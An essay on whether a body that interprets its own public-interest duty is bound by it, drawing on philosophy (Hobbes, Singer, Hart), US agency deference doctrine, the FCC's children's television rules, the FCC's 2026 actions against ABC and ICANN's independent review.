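# Can a Public-Interest Duty Bind the Body That Defines It?

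## Why a duty one interprets oneself may fail to bind

A public-interest duty is an obligation to serve the public and not only an organisation's owners or members. Some come from statutes, and others from an organisation's own charter or published policies. OpenAI, for example, gave itself the mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. The wording is nearly always broad, because nobody can foresee every decision the duty will govern. Somebody must therefore work out what the words require in a particular case, and often it is the organisation that owes the duty.

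According to an old argument, a body is not bound at all by a duty that it interprets itself. There are good replies to this argument, but they show less than they first seem to. American administrative law provides some evidence about how bodies behave when they interpret their own rules.

### Bound only to oneself

The argument usually starts from a passage by the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Of Civill Lawes*, chapter 26 of *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes thought that a sovereign, the person or assembly that makes a country's laws, does not have to obey them. He reasoned that a sovereign can repeal any law that gets in the way, and that someone who can be free whenever he likes is already free, so "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound."

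In 1959 the American philosopher Marcus Singer turned the same thought into a paradox about morality. Daniel Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself* (2020), sets out Singer's three premises. If one person owes another a duty, the other has a matching right. Anyone with such a right can waive it, which ends the duty. And nobody can release himself from an obligation. If someone owed a duty to himself, the first two premises would imply that he could release himself from it, which contradicts the third. Singer concluded that nobody can owe a duty to himself.

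Muñoz rejects the third premise, building on the philosopher G.A. Cohen's reply to Hobbes that a lawmaker who can repeal a law is still bound by it until they do. Muñoz argues that Hobbes's dictum also fails logically. If ◊p means "p is permissible", the dictum becomes ◊◊p → ◊p, which says that whatever one may make permissible is already permissible. But if Carol's neighbour may ask to borrow her bicycle, and may ride it if she agrees, it does not follow that the neighbour may ride it without asking.

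So a duty that its holder can get out of can be a real duty, but Muñoz concedes that it may give its holder no reason to act. If a driver has promised a friend a lift from the airport and knows the friend would happily let him off, the promise gives him a reason not to leave the friend stranded without a call. But it gives him no reason to drive to the airport, since he could just as well call and get out of it. Muñoz's general principle is that a reason against doing something cannot depend for its force on one's not doing it. A duty that disappears as soon as its holder decides to violate it therefore gives no reason against violating it.

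Philosophers disagree about whether a duty one can waive is really a duty. Paul Schofield, whose objection appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself*, sees no reason to call it one. Janis David Schaab, in *Binding Oneself*, maintains that it may still give reasons to comply. For organisations, the most useful suggestion is probably Kanygina's, which the encyclopedia also discusses. She argues that letting oneself off counts only if one does it autonomously, so a careless or weak-willed decision to ignore the duty does not release one from it. An amendment procedure can similarly help distinguish release from breach. A charter that a board can rewrite in an afternoon barely constrains it, but if a change takes a year's notice and a vote of the members, the body must publicly release itself from a duty before it can disregard that duty without breaching it.

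A duty to the public seems to escape the paradox, because the organisation owes it to somebody else. Jean-Jacques Rousseau relied on this difference. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Obligations to Oneself* summarise his view, a citizen can owe duties to the sovereign people, being only a part of it, but the sovereign cannot owe any to itself. A company or an agency is likewise only a small part of the public. Its duty might even be harder to get out of than an ordinary promise. Muñoz discusses a case, due to Daniel Kading, in which A promises B to do something after B's death, and B can then no longer release A. The public is alive, but it has no single voice with which to release the organisation.

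Self-interpretation brings the trouble back by another route. An organisation that cannot cancel its duty can still find, case by case, that the duty does not reach what it wants to do. Hobbes saw how close the two powers lie. He insisted that the sovereign appoint every interpreter of the law, since otherwise a crafty reading could displace the sovereign's meaning and "the Interpreter becomes the Legislator." In steps, the argument runs:

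1. A duty binds a body only if some action the body might want to take would breach it.
2. Whether an action breaches the duty depends on what the duty's words require in that case.
3. The body under the duty decides what the words require, and nobody else's reading counts.
4. So an action is a breach only if the body itself reads the words as forbidding it.
5. A body that wants to take an action can always read the words as allowing it.
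6. So nothing the body wants to do will be a breach, and the duty does not bind it.

### Being wrong with the last word

Step 4, the claim that a breach exists only where the body sees one, resembles a remark in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), §258. Wittgenstein imagines someone who keeps a diary of a private sensation and writes "S" on each day it occurs. Nothing outside the diarist's own impression can show whether today's sensation is the same as last week's. Wittgenstein writes that here "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", and concludes that talk of being right has lost its sense. A body that alone interprets its duty seems to be in the same position, since it cannot really get the duty right if it cannot get it wrong.

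The comparison with Wittgenstein's diarist is not exact, though, because a charter is a public document in a shared language. Journalists, employees and rivals can read it and conclude that the organisation has misread it. The organisation therefore has a standard to be measured against, which the diarist does not, and lacks only a judge with the authority to apply it.

In chapter 7 of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart distinguished final rulings from infallible ones, in answer to people who held that the law is whatever the highest court says it is. If players who have been scoring their own game add an official scorer whose rulings are final, they can no longer overturn a ruling. But the scoring rule stays the same, and the scorer's job is to apply it as well as he can, so a player who says "that was a goal and he missed it" may be right. Hart contrasted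 this with "scorer's discretion", a different game from the one football or cricket players take themselves to be playing. Its only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer announces, so no ruling could be a mistake.

This is a good answer to step 4. A final reading can still be false, so a body with the last word on its duty can violate it. But the answer helps the public less than one might hope, because it shows that there is an error for outsiders to point to without giving any of them the power to correct it. Hart himself allowed that if a scorer's wild rulings went on long enough and the players accepted them, they would at some point be playing a different game, "scorer's discretion". An organisation that interprets its own duty also lacks the neutrality of Hart's scorer, who is on neither team, because it is judging its own conduct.

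### Six powers

Much of the confusion in this area comes from treating "control over the duty" as one thing. At least six powers are involved, and different people can hold them:

- to write the duty, and so to choose how much the words leave open;
- to interpret it, which means deciding what the words require in a given case;
- to judge compliance, which means establishing what the body did and whether that was enough;
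- to amend the text, perhaps after a dispute about it has begun;
- to complain, which in a court requires standing, the legal right to bring the claim;
- to sanction, or attach some cost to a breach.

Interpreting a duty and judging compliance with it are separate powers, though they are easily confused. A court might rule that "safe" means fewer than one failure in a thousand and still depend on the company's own count of its failures. Moving only one power to an outside body doesn't help much either. A court with full authority to interpret a duty does nothing until somebody with standing sues.

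An outsider who interprets the duty may give more or less weight to the body's own reading. Lawyers call this weight deference. Under *de novo* review, the outsider gives that reading no weight and interprets the duty afresh.

An invented example shows how far these arrangements differ. Suppose a body has a duty not to cause "excessive harm". It has four possible actions, and everyone agrees that their harms are 5, 25, 45 and 70 on a scale from 0 to 100. The duty forbids any action above a certain limit, but the text doesn't state the limit, and a fair reading allows any limit from 20 to 50.

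| Who settles the limit | Limit | Harm 5 | Harm 25 | Harm 45 | Harm 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The body, choosing the loosest fair reading | 50 | allowed | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| A deferential reviewer, who accepts any plausible reading | 50 | allowed | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| An independent reviewer, who reads the text afresh | 30 | allowed | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
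| The body, after amending the text | 80 | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |

On every fair reading, the first action is allowed and the last, with a harm of 70, is forbidden. Interpretation decides only the two in the middle, and on the loosest fair reading both are allowed. Step 5 of the argument, that a body can always read the words as allowing what it wants, was therefore too strong. A body that reads the words fairly cannot interpret them as allowing the last action.

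The deferential reviewer makes no difference in the table, but only because the body chose a reading the text allows. With no reviewer, the body could have read "excessive" as anything above 75, and nobody could have overruled it. A deferential reviewer would reject that reading, but would let the body choose among the readings the text allows. The independent reviewer also forbids the action at 45, but not the one at 25, which a stricter independent reviewer with a threshold of 20 would have forbidden too. Independent review gives the public a reading by someone with no stake in the answer, though not necessarily the reading the public would like best.

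Amendment defeats all of them, because even the most independent reviewer has to apply a limit of 80 once the text contains it. Cohen's point against Hobbes still holds in one respect. If the body took the action at 70 before the amendment, it committed a breach, unless the new text applies retroactively.

The duty's wording also matters. If it had been vaguer and fit any limit from 20 to 80, the body could have chosen 80, a deferential reviewer would have had to accept that choice, and all four actions would have gone ahead without any amendment. A body that writes its own rules and expects deference seems to have a motive to write them vaguely.

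### American agencies and their own regulations

Federal agencies in the United States work under similar conditions. Congress passes a statute, an agency fills in the detail with regulations, and people then dispute what the regulations mean. The agency normally has to publish a proposal and take public comments before it issues or changes a regulation. That process is slow, but the agency can interpret an existing regulation by sending a letter.

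In *Bowles v. Seminole Rock & Sand Co.* (1945) the Supreme Court told judges to accept an agency's reading of its own regulation unless that reading was "plainly erroneous or inconsistent with the regulation." The Court unanimously restated the rule in *Auer v. Robbins* (1997), and lawyers have called it Auer deference since. Daniel Walters's *The Self-Delegation False Alarm* (2019) gives an example of the freedom this allowed agencies. A Department of Education regulation lets schools keep separate toilets for each sex if they are comparable, but does not mention transgender students. In a January 2015 opinion letter, the department read it as requiring schools to treat those students according to their gender identity, and in 2016 a federal appeals court deferred to the letter. A new administration withdrew that guidance in 2017, and the regulation stayed the same throughout.

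The legal scholar John Manning made the standard objection in the *Columbia Law Review* in 1996. An agency that both writes a rule and controls its meaning has less reason to write clearly, because the courts will back whatever it later decides the rule meant. Manning's leading example, as Walters recounts, was a Medicare regulation that promised hospitals "equitable and proper payment". The Supreme Court had let the health secretary rely on that phrase to depart from ordinary accounting principles when calculating what hospitals were owed. Justice Antonin Scalia, who had written the *Auer* opinion, came to accept the objection and by 2011 was arguing that the doctrine encouraged agencies to write vague rules.

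Sunstein and Vermeule defended Auer deference in *The Unbearable Rightness of Auer* (2017). They argued that the constitutional objections to it, if taken seriously, would condemn much of modern government, where agencies routinely combine functions. They also accused the critics of a "sign fallacy", which is treating evidence of an incentive's direction as evidence of its strength.

In *Kisor v. Wilkie*, James Kisor, a Vietnam veteran, sought disability benefits back to 1983 for post-traumatic stress disorder. According to Amy Howe, the Department of Veterans Affairs agreed that he had the condition but refused the earlier payments, and an appeals court deferred to the department's reading of its own regulation. On June 26, 2019, the Supreme Court declined by five votes to four to overrule *Auer*, according to SCOTUSblog's *Kisor v. Wilkie*.

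The U.S. Supreme Court did narrow this deference. Under Justice Elena Kagan's 2019 opinion for the Court, a judge must first try to settle a regulation's meaning from its text, structure, history and purpose, and may consider deferring to the agency only if the regulation is still genuinely ambiguous. The agency's reading must then be reasonable, which the Congressional Research Service's *Kisor v. Wilkie* explains as falling within the zone of ambiguity that the judge has found. Finally, to merit deference, the reading must be the agency's official position, draw on its expertise, and reflect considered judgment rather than a convenient argument for the lawsuit at hand. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *What Kisor Means for the Future of Auer Deference* counts these last three requirements separately, making five steps in all.

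Under *Kisor*, the reviewer in the invented example must narrow the range before deferring. If a careful reading shows that the text fits only limits from 28 to 35, the body loses the action at 45 even under deference. Justice Brett Kavanaugh would have gone further. He observed that umpires at Wrigley Field do not defer to the Cubs manager's interpretation of the ground rules. The appeals court reconsidered Kisor's case in 2020, decided that the regulation was clear without any deference, and ruled against him again. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in 2024, the Supreme Court ended the separate practice of deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes but did not overrule *Kisor*.

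### Did deference make rules vaguer?

Kagan's opinion dismissed the charge that agencies write vague regulations on purpose, finding "no real evidence" for it, as Courthouse News Service reported. Walters had already looked for such evidence. He gathered 1,218 final rules that the White House had reviewed, published by 28 departments, agencies and boards between 1982 and 2016. All were "economically significant", which roughly means that they affect the economy by at least $100 million a year.

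Software scored the text of each rule for vagueness in four ways. The simplest measure was the share of words such as "reasonable", "appropriate" and "feasible". A laxity score subtracted the share of commands ("must", "shall") from the share of permissive words ("may", "should"). Another score, borrowed from research on judicial opinions, measured how much the text contained hedging and the weighing of competing considerations. The last used a database of word relations to find general terms where narrower ones were available. As a check, twelve people rated sentences from food-labelling rules, and their ratings separated the sentences the software had scored as vague from those it had scored as clear.

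The main test used each measure's trend before 1997 to forecast what would have happened without *Auer*, and compared that forecast with the trend afterwards. If Manning was right, vagueness should have risen faster than forecast. Three of the measures showed no statistically significant change in trend, and the fourth, laxity, changed in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicts. Laxity had been rising by 0.014 to 0.026 a year, depending on the controls, and after *Auer* that yearly trend fell by 0.031 to 0.040. Simple averages support the critics slightly more. Vague legal terms became rarer after 1997, but average laxity was higher than before, as one would expect of a measure that had risen for fifteen years and then begun to fall.

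Walters also asked whether agencies that had recently won cases thanks to *Auer* wrote vaguer rules one or two years later. Only one measure, the use of general terms, showed a significant link of the kind the theory predicts, and only after two years.

Walters offers several explanations for why agencies would pass up the chance to write vague rules. Officials, like other people, care more about this year's problems than about flexibility in ten years' time. They also expect elections, and a clear rule is harder for the next administration to reinterpret. Finally, since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, judges have taken a "hard look" at the reasons behind new rules, so agencies must justify a rule in detail, which is difficult to do while leaving its content vague.

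The result deserves weight, with some reservations. Walters notes that failing to detect an effect does not prove that the effect is zero. Rules of this size get unusually close vetting, although a smaller check on other significant rules from three agencies also found no effect. The sample leaves out independent commissions, such as the Federal Communications Commission, because the White House does not review their rules. More importantly, the study measures how agencies write, not what they do with vagueness that is already there. The dispute over school toilets required only a silence that somebody later found useful, not deliberately vague drafting. The pressures that kept agencies honest also do not apply everywhere. A company drafting its own charter faces no public comment period and no court demanding reasons for each clause.

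### The case for judging one's own cause

Forbidding self-interpretation because it is risky would follow the legal maxim *nemo iudex in sua causa*, that no one should be judge in his own case, but American public law constantly breaks that maxim. Legislators set their own salaries, each Supreme Court justice rules on requests that he or she step aside for bias, and agencies decide cases that they themselves have investigated and brought, under rules they wrote. Adrian Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, calls the maxim a misleading half-truth.

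Vermeule argues that some of this is unavoidable. Justice Joseph Story observed in 1816 that the final decision has to rest somewhere and is open to abuse wherever it rests. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron has used the same point against the idea that courts must police legislatures because legislatures cannot police themselves, since a court with the last word also rules on the limits of its own power. They are right that somebody must always have the last word, but it need not be the party whose conduct is in question. A court that interprets a company's charter may be the judge of its own authority, but it has no stake in whether the company gets to do what it wants.

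Vermeule's other arguments concern the drawbacks of forbidding bodies to judge their own cases. The people who know most about a question often have a stake in it. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975) the Supreme Court allowed a state medical board to investigate doctors and then rule on the charges, partly because a ban on combining those roles would have invalidated too many procedures that worked well. Self-judging can also protect a body's independence. At the Philadelphia Convention of 1787, James Madison thought it indecent for members of Congress to set their own pay. But if the states paid them, the states would control them, and the Convention left the matter to Congress.

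An outside judge may also be only formally independent. Vermeule cites the independent commission that draws Arizona's electoral districts, whose chair the state's governor and senate removed in 2011 after the governor accused her of favouring Democrats. In that case another outside body, the state's supreme court, protected the commission by reinstating her within weeks.

Vermeule advises asking what other protections exist before insisting on an impartial judge. For example, each house of Congress decides for itself whether to expel a member, which could tempt a majority to expel its opponents. The Constitutional Convention left this power with each house but, on Madison's motion, required a two-thirds vote. A rule like this can make a self-serving reading hard to adopt even when a body interprets its own duty.

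Sometimes the only check on a party that interprets its own duty is that the other party can retaliate. Early rounds of local tennis tournaments have no money for referees, so each player calls the balls that land on her own side of the net. A player who cheats can expect her opponent to cheat in return, and this keeps most calls fair for a while. Vermeule considers the arrangement fragile. Players favour themselves even when they are trying to cooperate, and blatantly self-serving calls become more common late in the match, when calls matter most and few points remain in which to retaliate.

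## American broadcasters and educational television for children

American television stations use the public airwaves for free, and federal law makes them serve the public in return. The Communications Act of 1934 created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to license them. Under *47 U.S.C.A. § 307*, the FCC grants a licence if doing so will serve the "public convenience, interest, or necessity". Congress took this standard from an earlier radio law and did not define it. A television licence now lasts up to eight years. At renewal, the FCC considers whether the station has served the public interest, but it rarely takes a licence away.

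In 1990 Congress made one part of this duty more specific. Commercial stations were showing very little educational television for children, mostly because advertisers pay for large audiences with money to spend. Children's audiences are small, and educational shows divide them further by age, because a programme that teaches a five-year-old will bore a ten-year-old. The Children's Television Act told the FCC to consider, at each renewal, whether a station had served children's "educational and informational needs", partly through programmes "specifically designed" to do so.

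The Act did not say how many hours were enough, and committees in both houses of Congress wrote that they were not requiring a number. The FCC's first rules, in 1991, added little. According to the FCC's *Policies and Rules Concerning Children's Television Programming* (1995), those rules counted any programme that furthered a child's positive development "in any respect". Stations had to air some full-length educational shows, but could choose when and how many. Each station listed the shows it thought qualified in its renewal application. Although Congress had written the duty and the FCC judged compliance, in practice the stations interpreted it.

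### What the stations counted

In 1992 the Center for Media Education, a Washington advocacy group, worked with a Georgetown University law institute to examine the renewal applications of 58 stations in eight states, the first that had to file under the new law. *TV Stations Faulted for Dearth of Educational Fare* (Walsh, 1992) reported that a station in Jackson, Mississippi, had listed the cartoons *Alvin & the Chipmunks*, *Beetlejuice* and *Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles* as educational. A Detroit station listed an episode of *Super Mario Brothers 4* because in it "Yoshi learns to have more self-confidence". A New Orleans station claimed that a rerun of the old comedy *Leave It to Beaver*, in which one boy confronts another with his fist, dealt with communication and trust. Another broadcaster, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993), defended *G.I. Joe* by saying that its heroes fight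 an evil capable of destroying society. Some stations had bought new shows that were educational, but broadcast them at 5:30 or 6 in the morning.

The National Association of Broadcasters, the stations' trade body, replied that these filings covered only the first months of the law, when stations did not know how the FCC would react and so listed "everything but the kitchen sink". This is partly fair, since a station with good programmes might have added the cartoons for safety, but the excuse should have weakened with time. In early 1993 the FCC announced that it would no longer accept *The Jetsons* or *The Flintstones* and held up seven renewals, as The Christian Science Monitor's *FCC and 7 A.M. Follies* reported. The communication researcher Dale Kunkel was still complaining in Education Week (1995) that stations counted shows as educational when they clearly did not educate anyone.

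Kunkel and Canepa (1994), in *Broadcasters' License Renewal Claims Regarding Children's Educational Programming*, examined the reports of 48 stations that sought licence renewal in 1992. The stations reported an average of about three and a half hours a week of programmes specifically designed to educate children, though many of the programmes were of questionable educational value. Kunkel told the FCC that more than a quarter of stations had broken its reporting rules, some by submitting only lists of titles.

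In the trade body's own survey, for the autumn of 1993, stations claimed an average of 3.6 hours a week. The industry's critics had also counted claimed hours and had nearly the same number, but the two sides drew opposite conclusions from it because they disagreed about whether the claims were true.

Squire Rushnell, a former head of children's television at ABC, reported that the three big networks together offered 11¼ hours a week of educational children's shows in 1980 and only 1¾ in 1990, and planned 5¾ for the 1994/95 season. The rise after 1990 suggests that even the loose version of the law had some effect, although the trade body disputed his numbers and the FCC had already begun talking about stricter rules. Five years after Congress passed the Act, the FCC, which was in charge of enforcing it, concluded that it could not determine from any of the studies how much educational programming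 was on the air, so it did not know whether the Act was working.

### The three-hour guideline

In 1995 the FCC considered three options: monitoring the industry for a few more years, setting a number of hours that would guarantee approval at license renewal, or making a number compulsory. The association of independent stations had suggested a guideline of two hours a week, but the National Association of Broadcasters objected to any numerical guideline. One of its executives said in a statement quoted by Education Week (1993) that Congress had "clearly rejected the concept of quotas", and the FCC itself had read the Act that way in 1991. In August 1996 the FCC changed its position and adopted the second option. According to its *Broadcast Services; Children's Television* (1996), the congressional committees had only declined to require a number, which left the agency free to choose one.

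The first step was to define "core" programming, the kind that would count in full. The definition had six parts, some easier for an outsider to check than others.

| A core programme must | Who can tell whether it does |
|---|---|
| air between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m. | anyone with a television schedule |
| last at least 30 minutes | anyone with a television schedule |
| have a regular weekly slot | FCC staff, who also decide how many cancellations to tolerate |
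| carry an on-air label as educational | anyone watching |
| have a written educational aim and a target age group | anyone who reads the station's report, though the station writes both |
| have educating children as "a significant purpose" | the station, if it judges in good faith |

The time limits addressed the scheduling of educational programmes in the early morning. Stations were airing about a fifth of these programmes before 7 a.m. On weekdays, about 1.3 million children were watching television at 6 a.m., compared with 5.1 million at 7 a.m.

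The last part of the definition mattered most for quality, and the FCC was cautious about it. It ruled out entertainment with a small lesson attached to the beginning or end. Otherwise, it would "ordinarily rely on the good faith judgment of broadcasters" and review their choices only as a last resort. It also declined to require stations to consult educational experts.

The second step, which took effect in September 1997, let FCC staff approve the children's part of a renewal application if the station had averaged three hours a week of core programming over six months, including reruns. A station with somewhat less could make up the difference with specials and short segments if its programming as a whole showed an equal commitment. A station that met neither test went before the full Commission, where it could still argue that it had served children in other ways, such as by sponsoring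 educational shows on a rival station. The penalties for failing ranged from a letter of admonition to fines, shortened licences and, in extreme cases, a hearing on whether to renew the licence.

The third step was publicity. Besides labelling its core shows on air, a station had to identify them to the publishers of programme guides, name an employee to take comments from the public, and write a quarterly report explaining how each show met the definition. The FCC wanted parents to do most of the judging. One reason was that the First Amendment limits the government's power over what broadcasters say, and an official who judges how well a cartoon teaches comes close to deciding what it should teach. The FCC stressed in its order that stations could meet the guideline with programmes on any topic and from any viewpoint.

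The three-hour guideline was not demanding, since stations had reported a higher average in 1992. It could therefore improve educational programming only by getting the stations that aired the least to air more, or by disqualifying some of the programs that other stations had been counting as educational.

### Three hours of what?

Stations mostly supplied the required hours of educational programming. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2000), a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, evaluated the first three years and found broadcasters "fairly consistent" in their response. The FCC's review of 1997 to 1999, as summarised by HispanicAd, found that virtually all the stations it sampled were sending the required information to programme guides. However, affiliates of the three largest networks dropped nearly 10% of core broadcasts, generally for sport, with 16% dropped in the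 West and 5% in the East.

The evidence on quality is less favorable. *The Three-Hour Rule* (Schmitt, 1999), one of the Annenberg studies, evaluated the educational shows that commercial stations offered in Philadelphia and looked at other local markets. According to the media-criticism group FAIR, it found that a fifth of programming presented as educational had "little or no educational value". The programs on the 1992 lists would probably have scored worse, but the earlier studies examined what stations wrote in their applications, so the size of the improvement is hard to know.

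The rule did change how some people made television. The Center for Media Education's *A Field Guide to the Children's Television Act* (1997) describes how the producers of a *101 Dalmatians* cartoon series hired consultants from Project Zero, a research group at Harvard's school of education. When one consultant explained that you decide what to teach and then write the script, a writer replied, "Oh, you mean you think about what you want to teach first!" The consultants objected that the puppies faced no consequences for bad behaviour and just got lucky. ABC planned to air at least 13 episodes approved by the consultants, while the other 39 would go to other stations without the educational label. The executive producer expected the two sets to look very similar. Fox intended to fill two-thirds of its educational schedule with *Bobby's World*, a cartoon it had run for years.

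The mixture was much the same a decade later. In a 2008 content analysis for the advocacy group Children Now, Barbara Wilson, Dale Kunkel and Kristin Drogos rated 13% of educational shows highly educational, 63% moderately so and 23% minimally so. The guideline did not lead stations to compete over quantity either. The GAO's *FCC Could Improve Efforts to Oversee Children's Television Act Enforcement*, a 2011 report by Congress's audit office, found much more core programming on the air in 2010 than in 1998, but mainly because there were more stations and channels.

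There were limits to what a station could claim in good faith. In 2004 the United Church of Christ, which has long campaigned on broadcasting, asked the FCC to refuse renewal to two stations in the Cleveland area. TV Technology's *Children's programming rules* reported that the church's members and staff had watched the shows the stations claimed as educational and judged that they were not. One of the stations, WQHS, belonged to the Spanish-language network Univision, which had been counting a soap opera about twin girls who trade places. In 2007 Univision paid $24 million to settle the matter, then the largest payment the FCC had obtained from a broadcaster. But Univision's owners were selling the company and needed the FCC's approval, so they had an unusually strong reason to settle quickly.

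Most challenges had milder outcomes. FAIR noted in 2002 that the FCC had never refused a renewal over the educational requirements. When the FCC renewed some disputed licences in 2015, it warned in a footnote that its staff did not "automatically accept" a station's word and would ask for credible evidence. Broadcast Law Blog's *FCC renews television station licenses after challenges* (2015) advised stations to choose shows with clear educational goals unless they could produce experts to vouch for their choices. Occasional checks can still influence what a careful lawyer recommends. But such review rules out only implausible readings, much as a deferential court would, and "a significant purpose" can plausibly be read to cover a mediocre cartoon with a moral.

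In 2019 the FCC voted three to two to loosen its firmest requirements. It moved the start of the hours in which programs could count back to 6 a.m., let stations count a limited number of specials and short segments and shift some of the required hours to secondary channels, and replaced quarterly reports with annual ones. The majority argued that children had largely moved to cable and the internet. That argument may have some merit, but the 6 a.m. start also restored an hour that the FCC had taken away because so few children were awake to watch.

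The guideline worked best on hours, labels and time slots, which a parent could check against a television schedule. Stations complied with these requirements because a failure would have been obvious. But they still largely judged for themselves whether a show taught anything, and they had the same commercial reasons as in 1990 to judge generously.

### When the regulator interprets

The FCC could have gone further and judged educational quality itself. Its recent treatment of ABC is a good argument for its earlier restraint.

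In September 2025 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, an ally of President Donald Trump, objected to a monologue by the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Carr said companies could take action on Kimmel "or there is going to be additional work for the FCC ...", a remark that ABC (2026) later quoted in its lawsuit. ABC briefly suspended the show. On April 28, 2026, a day after Trump called for Kimmel to be fired over a joke about the first lady, the FCC ordered the eight stations that ABC owns to apply within thirty days to renew their licences, which were not due to expire until 2028 at the earliest. According to ABC, the agency had not demanded an early renewal in the more than fifty years before that week.

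The "public interest" came up directly in July, after ABC chose not to carry a speech by Trump on its broadcast network. Reason's *Brendan Carr Says ABC's Refusal To Air a Trump Speech Could Affect* (2026) reported that Carr suggested the decision would count in the licence review. In 2017, when Trump had called for action against the networks' licences, then FCC chairman Ajit Pai answered that the agency had no authority to revoke a licence over the content of a newscast. Congress had not changed the licensing standard in between, but the two chairmen, both Republicans serving under Trump, read it in opposite ways.

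Parts of the FCC's defence are serious. Carr argues that broadcasters get free use of airwaves worth billions of dollars as part of a bargain: "in exchange, you have to operate in the public interest" (Hindustan Times, *FCC chairman defends actions against ABC*). The FCC defended its children's rules in 1996 on much the same theory. Carr also denies that the early review has anything to do with Kimmel. The agency had been investigating since March 2025 whether the diversity policies of Disney, ABC's parent company, broke anti-discrimination rules. Carr told reporters that Disney was slow to hand over documents (Fox News, *FCC boss Brendan Carr maintains early ABC license renewal is about DEI*), and the FCC's rules allow it to call in a licence early when an investigation requires it. Finally, the agency argues that only a federal appeals court may review its orders (Shridhar, 2026, *American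 Broadcasting Companies, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*).

The investigation is the FCC's strongest argument, since it began a year before the joke and concerns a specific prohibition rather than a vague standard. Carr weakened that argument by tying the review to ABC's decision about the speech, which had nothing to do with hiring.

On November 25, 2026, federal judge Loren AliKhan halted the review. NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026) reported that she found ABC likely to prove retaliation for its speech, counted eleven times in two years that Trump had called for the network to lose its licences, and wrote that Carr had taken the president's rhetoric "as his marching orders". Her order is preliminary. The FCC says it is wrong on the facts and the law, and Carr has said the agency will appeal, according to CinemaBlend's *The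 FCC Still Has ABC And Jimmy Kimmel In Its Sights*.

ABC has not lost a licence, and legal experts told the Los Angeles Times (*As Kimmel mocks Trump, ABC's TV station licenses are under review*, 2026) that it probably never would, because the legal bar is high and an attempt to take one away would spend years in court. The pressure seems to have worked anyway. ABC's lawyers said that the network streamed Trump's speech online only because of this pressure. They also said that an interview with a Democratic Senate candidate went to YouTube instead of Kimmel's broadcast, and that the talk show *The View* stopped inviting candidates before the autumn elections. ABC has an obvious interest in saying it acted under duress. Still, a company can become careful about what it broadcasts when the people who renew its licences are watching, even if it does not expect to lose them.

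The vagueness that let a station call *Super Mario Brothers* educational in 1992 is much more dangerous when an official with power over licences can exploit it. The 1996 guideline gave such an official little discretion, since it would be hard to punish a network for its jokes by counting half-hour children's shows after 7 a.m. But a rule that leaves the regulator so little to judge also gives it little control over quality. It might have helped to let people with no stake in a station's profits or politics judge quality, as the *101 Dalmatians* producers did voluntarily, though somebody would still have had to choose those people.

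ABC's best protection was the court, another outside interpreter, but this protection was expensive and incomplete. The network had to sue, which a small station might not have dared to do. *Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC* (Kunzelman and Bedayn, 2026) reports that AliKhan also refused to forbid informal pressure, because ABC had not specified what future threats it feared. Her order stops the early renewals but does not prevent a chairman from making remarks like the one that preceded Kimmel's suspension.

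## ICANN and the global public interest

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a nonprofit in Los Angeles, provides for outside review in its own rules, whereas ABC had to sue in federal court before any outsider could overrule the FCC. People and companies harmed by ICANN's decisions can ask a panel of arbitrators to decide whether it has broken its founding documents, and the panel does not have to defer to ICANN's interpretation of them.

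ICANN coordinates the internet's system of names. Every web address ends in a top-level domain such as .com or .org, and ICANN decides which of these exist and on what terms. It signs a contract for each one with a registry operator, which sells names wholesale to registrars. Registrars, such as the American company Namecheap, sell them to everyone else. A charity that wants a .org address pays a registrar, which pays the Public Interest Registry (PIR), the nonprofit that runs .org. Only PIR can supply a .org name, and a charity that has used its address for twenty years cannot easily change it.

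### A public interest for others to define

ICANN is a Californian nonprofit with "charitable and public purposes" under its *Articles of Incorporation of Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (1998). Its current articles, from 2016, commit it to promoting "the global public interest in the operational stability of the Internet" and to working for the benefit of the internet community as a whole. They do not define the global public interest, but they require any determination of it to come from "the multistakeholder community" through an "inclusive bottom-up" process. That community includes registries, registrars, businesses, trademark lawyers, governments, engineers and ordinary users, who work out policies by consensus in councils and committees.

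On paper, then, ICANN wrote the duty but gave away much of the power to interpret it. There is a good case for this. No nation or organisation owns the internet, as ICANN's articles recognise, and if its directors alone defined the public interest, a small board in California would decide for the whole world. The people who run and use domain names also know things that directors do not. Critics doubt that this is enough, and an opinion article on CircleID, an internet policy site, asks whether a private body can govern a global public resource without the duties of fairness and accountability that public law imposes on governments.

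A more practical difficulty is that the board has to decide many things on which the community has never agreed. In 2015 a community working group on ICANN's accountability asked the board what criteria it used to decide whether a recommendation was contrary to the global public interest. According to Domain Mondo's *ICANN Accountability, What Is The Global Public Interest (GPI)?* (2015), a director pointed to the articles, which use the term without defining it. ICANN concedes in a discussion paper that putting the concept into practice "remains an ongoing challenge" after years of attempts.

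### The Independent Review Process

ICANN's bylaws have provided for outside review since 2002. Anyone materially affected by an ICANN decision may file a complaint under what is now the Independent Review Process (IRP), normally within 120 days of learning of the effect. An American arbitration body, the International Centre for Dispute Resolution, administers the case, and three arbitrators hear it. They decide whether ICANN broke its articles or bylaws, not whether its decision was wise. If they find a breach, they can declare it and recommend a response.

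The first ruling came in 2010, after ICANN turned down ICM Registry, a company that wanted to run .xxx, a domain for pornography. ICANN argued that the panel should defer to its board's judgment. The majority disagreed, holding that panels must review the board "objectively, not deferentially", as quoted in the International Centre for Dispute Resolution's *Final Declaration of the Independent Review Process Panel* (2022). But the arbitrators also described their conclusions as advisory, so ICANN could have ignored them. It approved .xxx in 2011.

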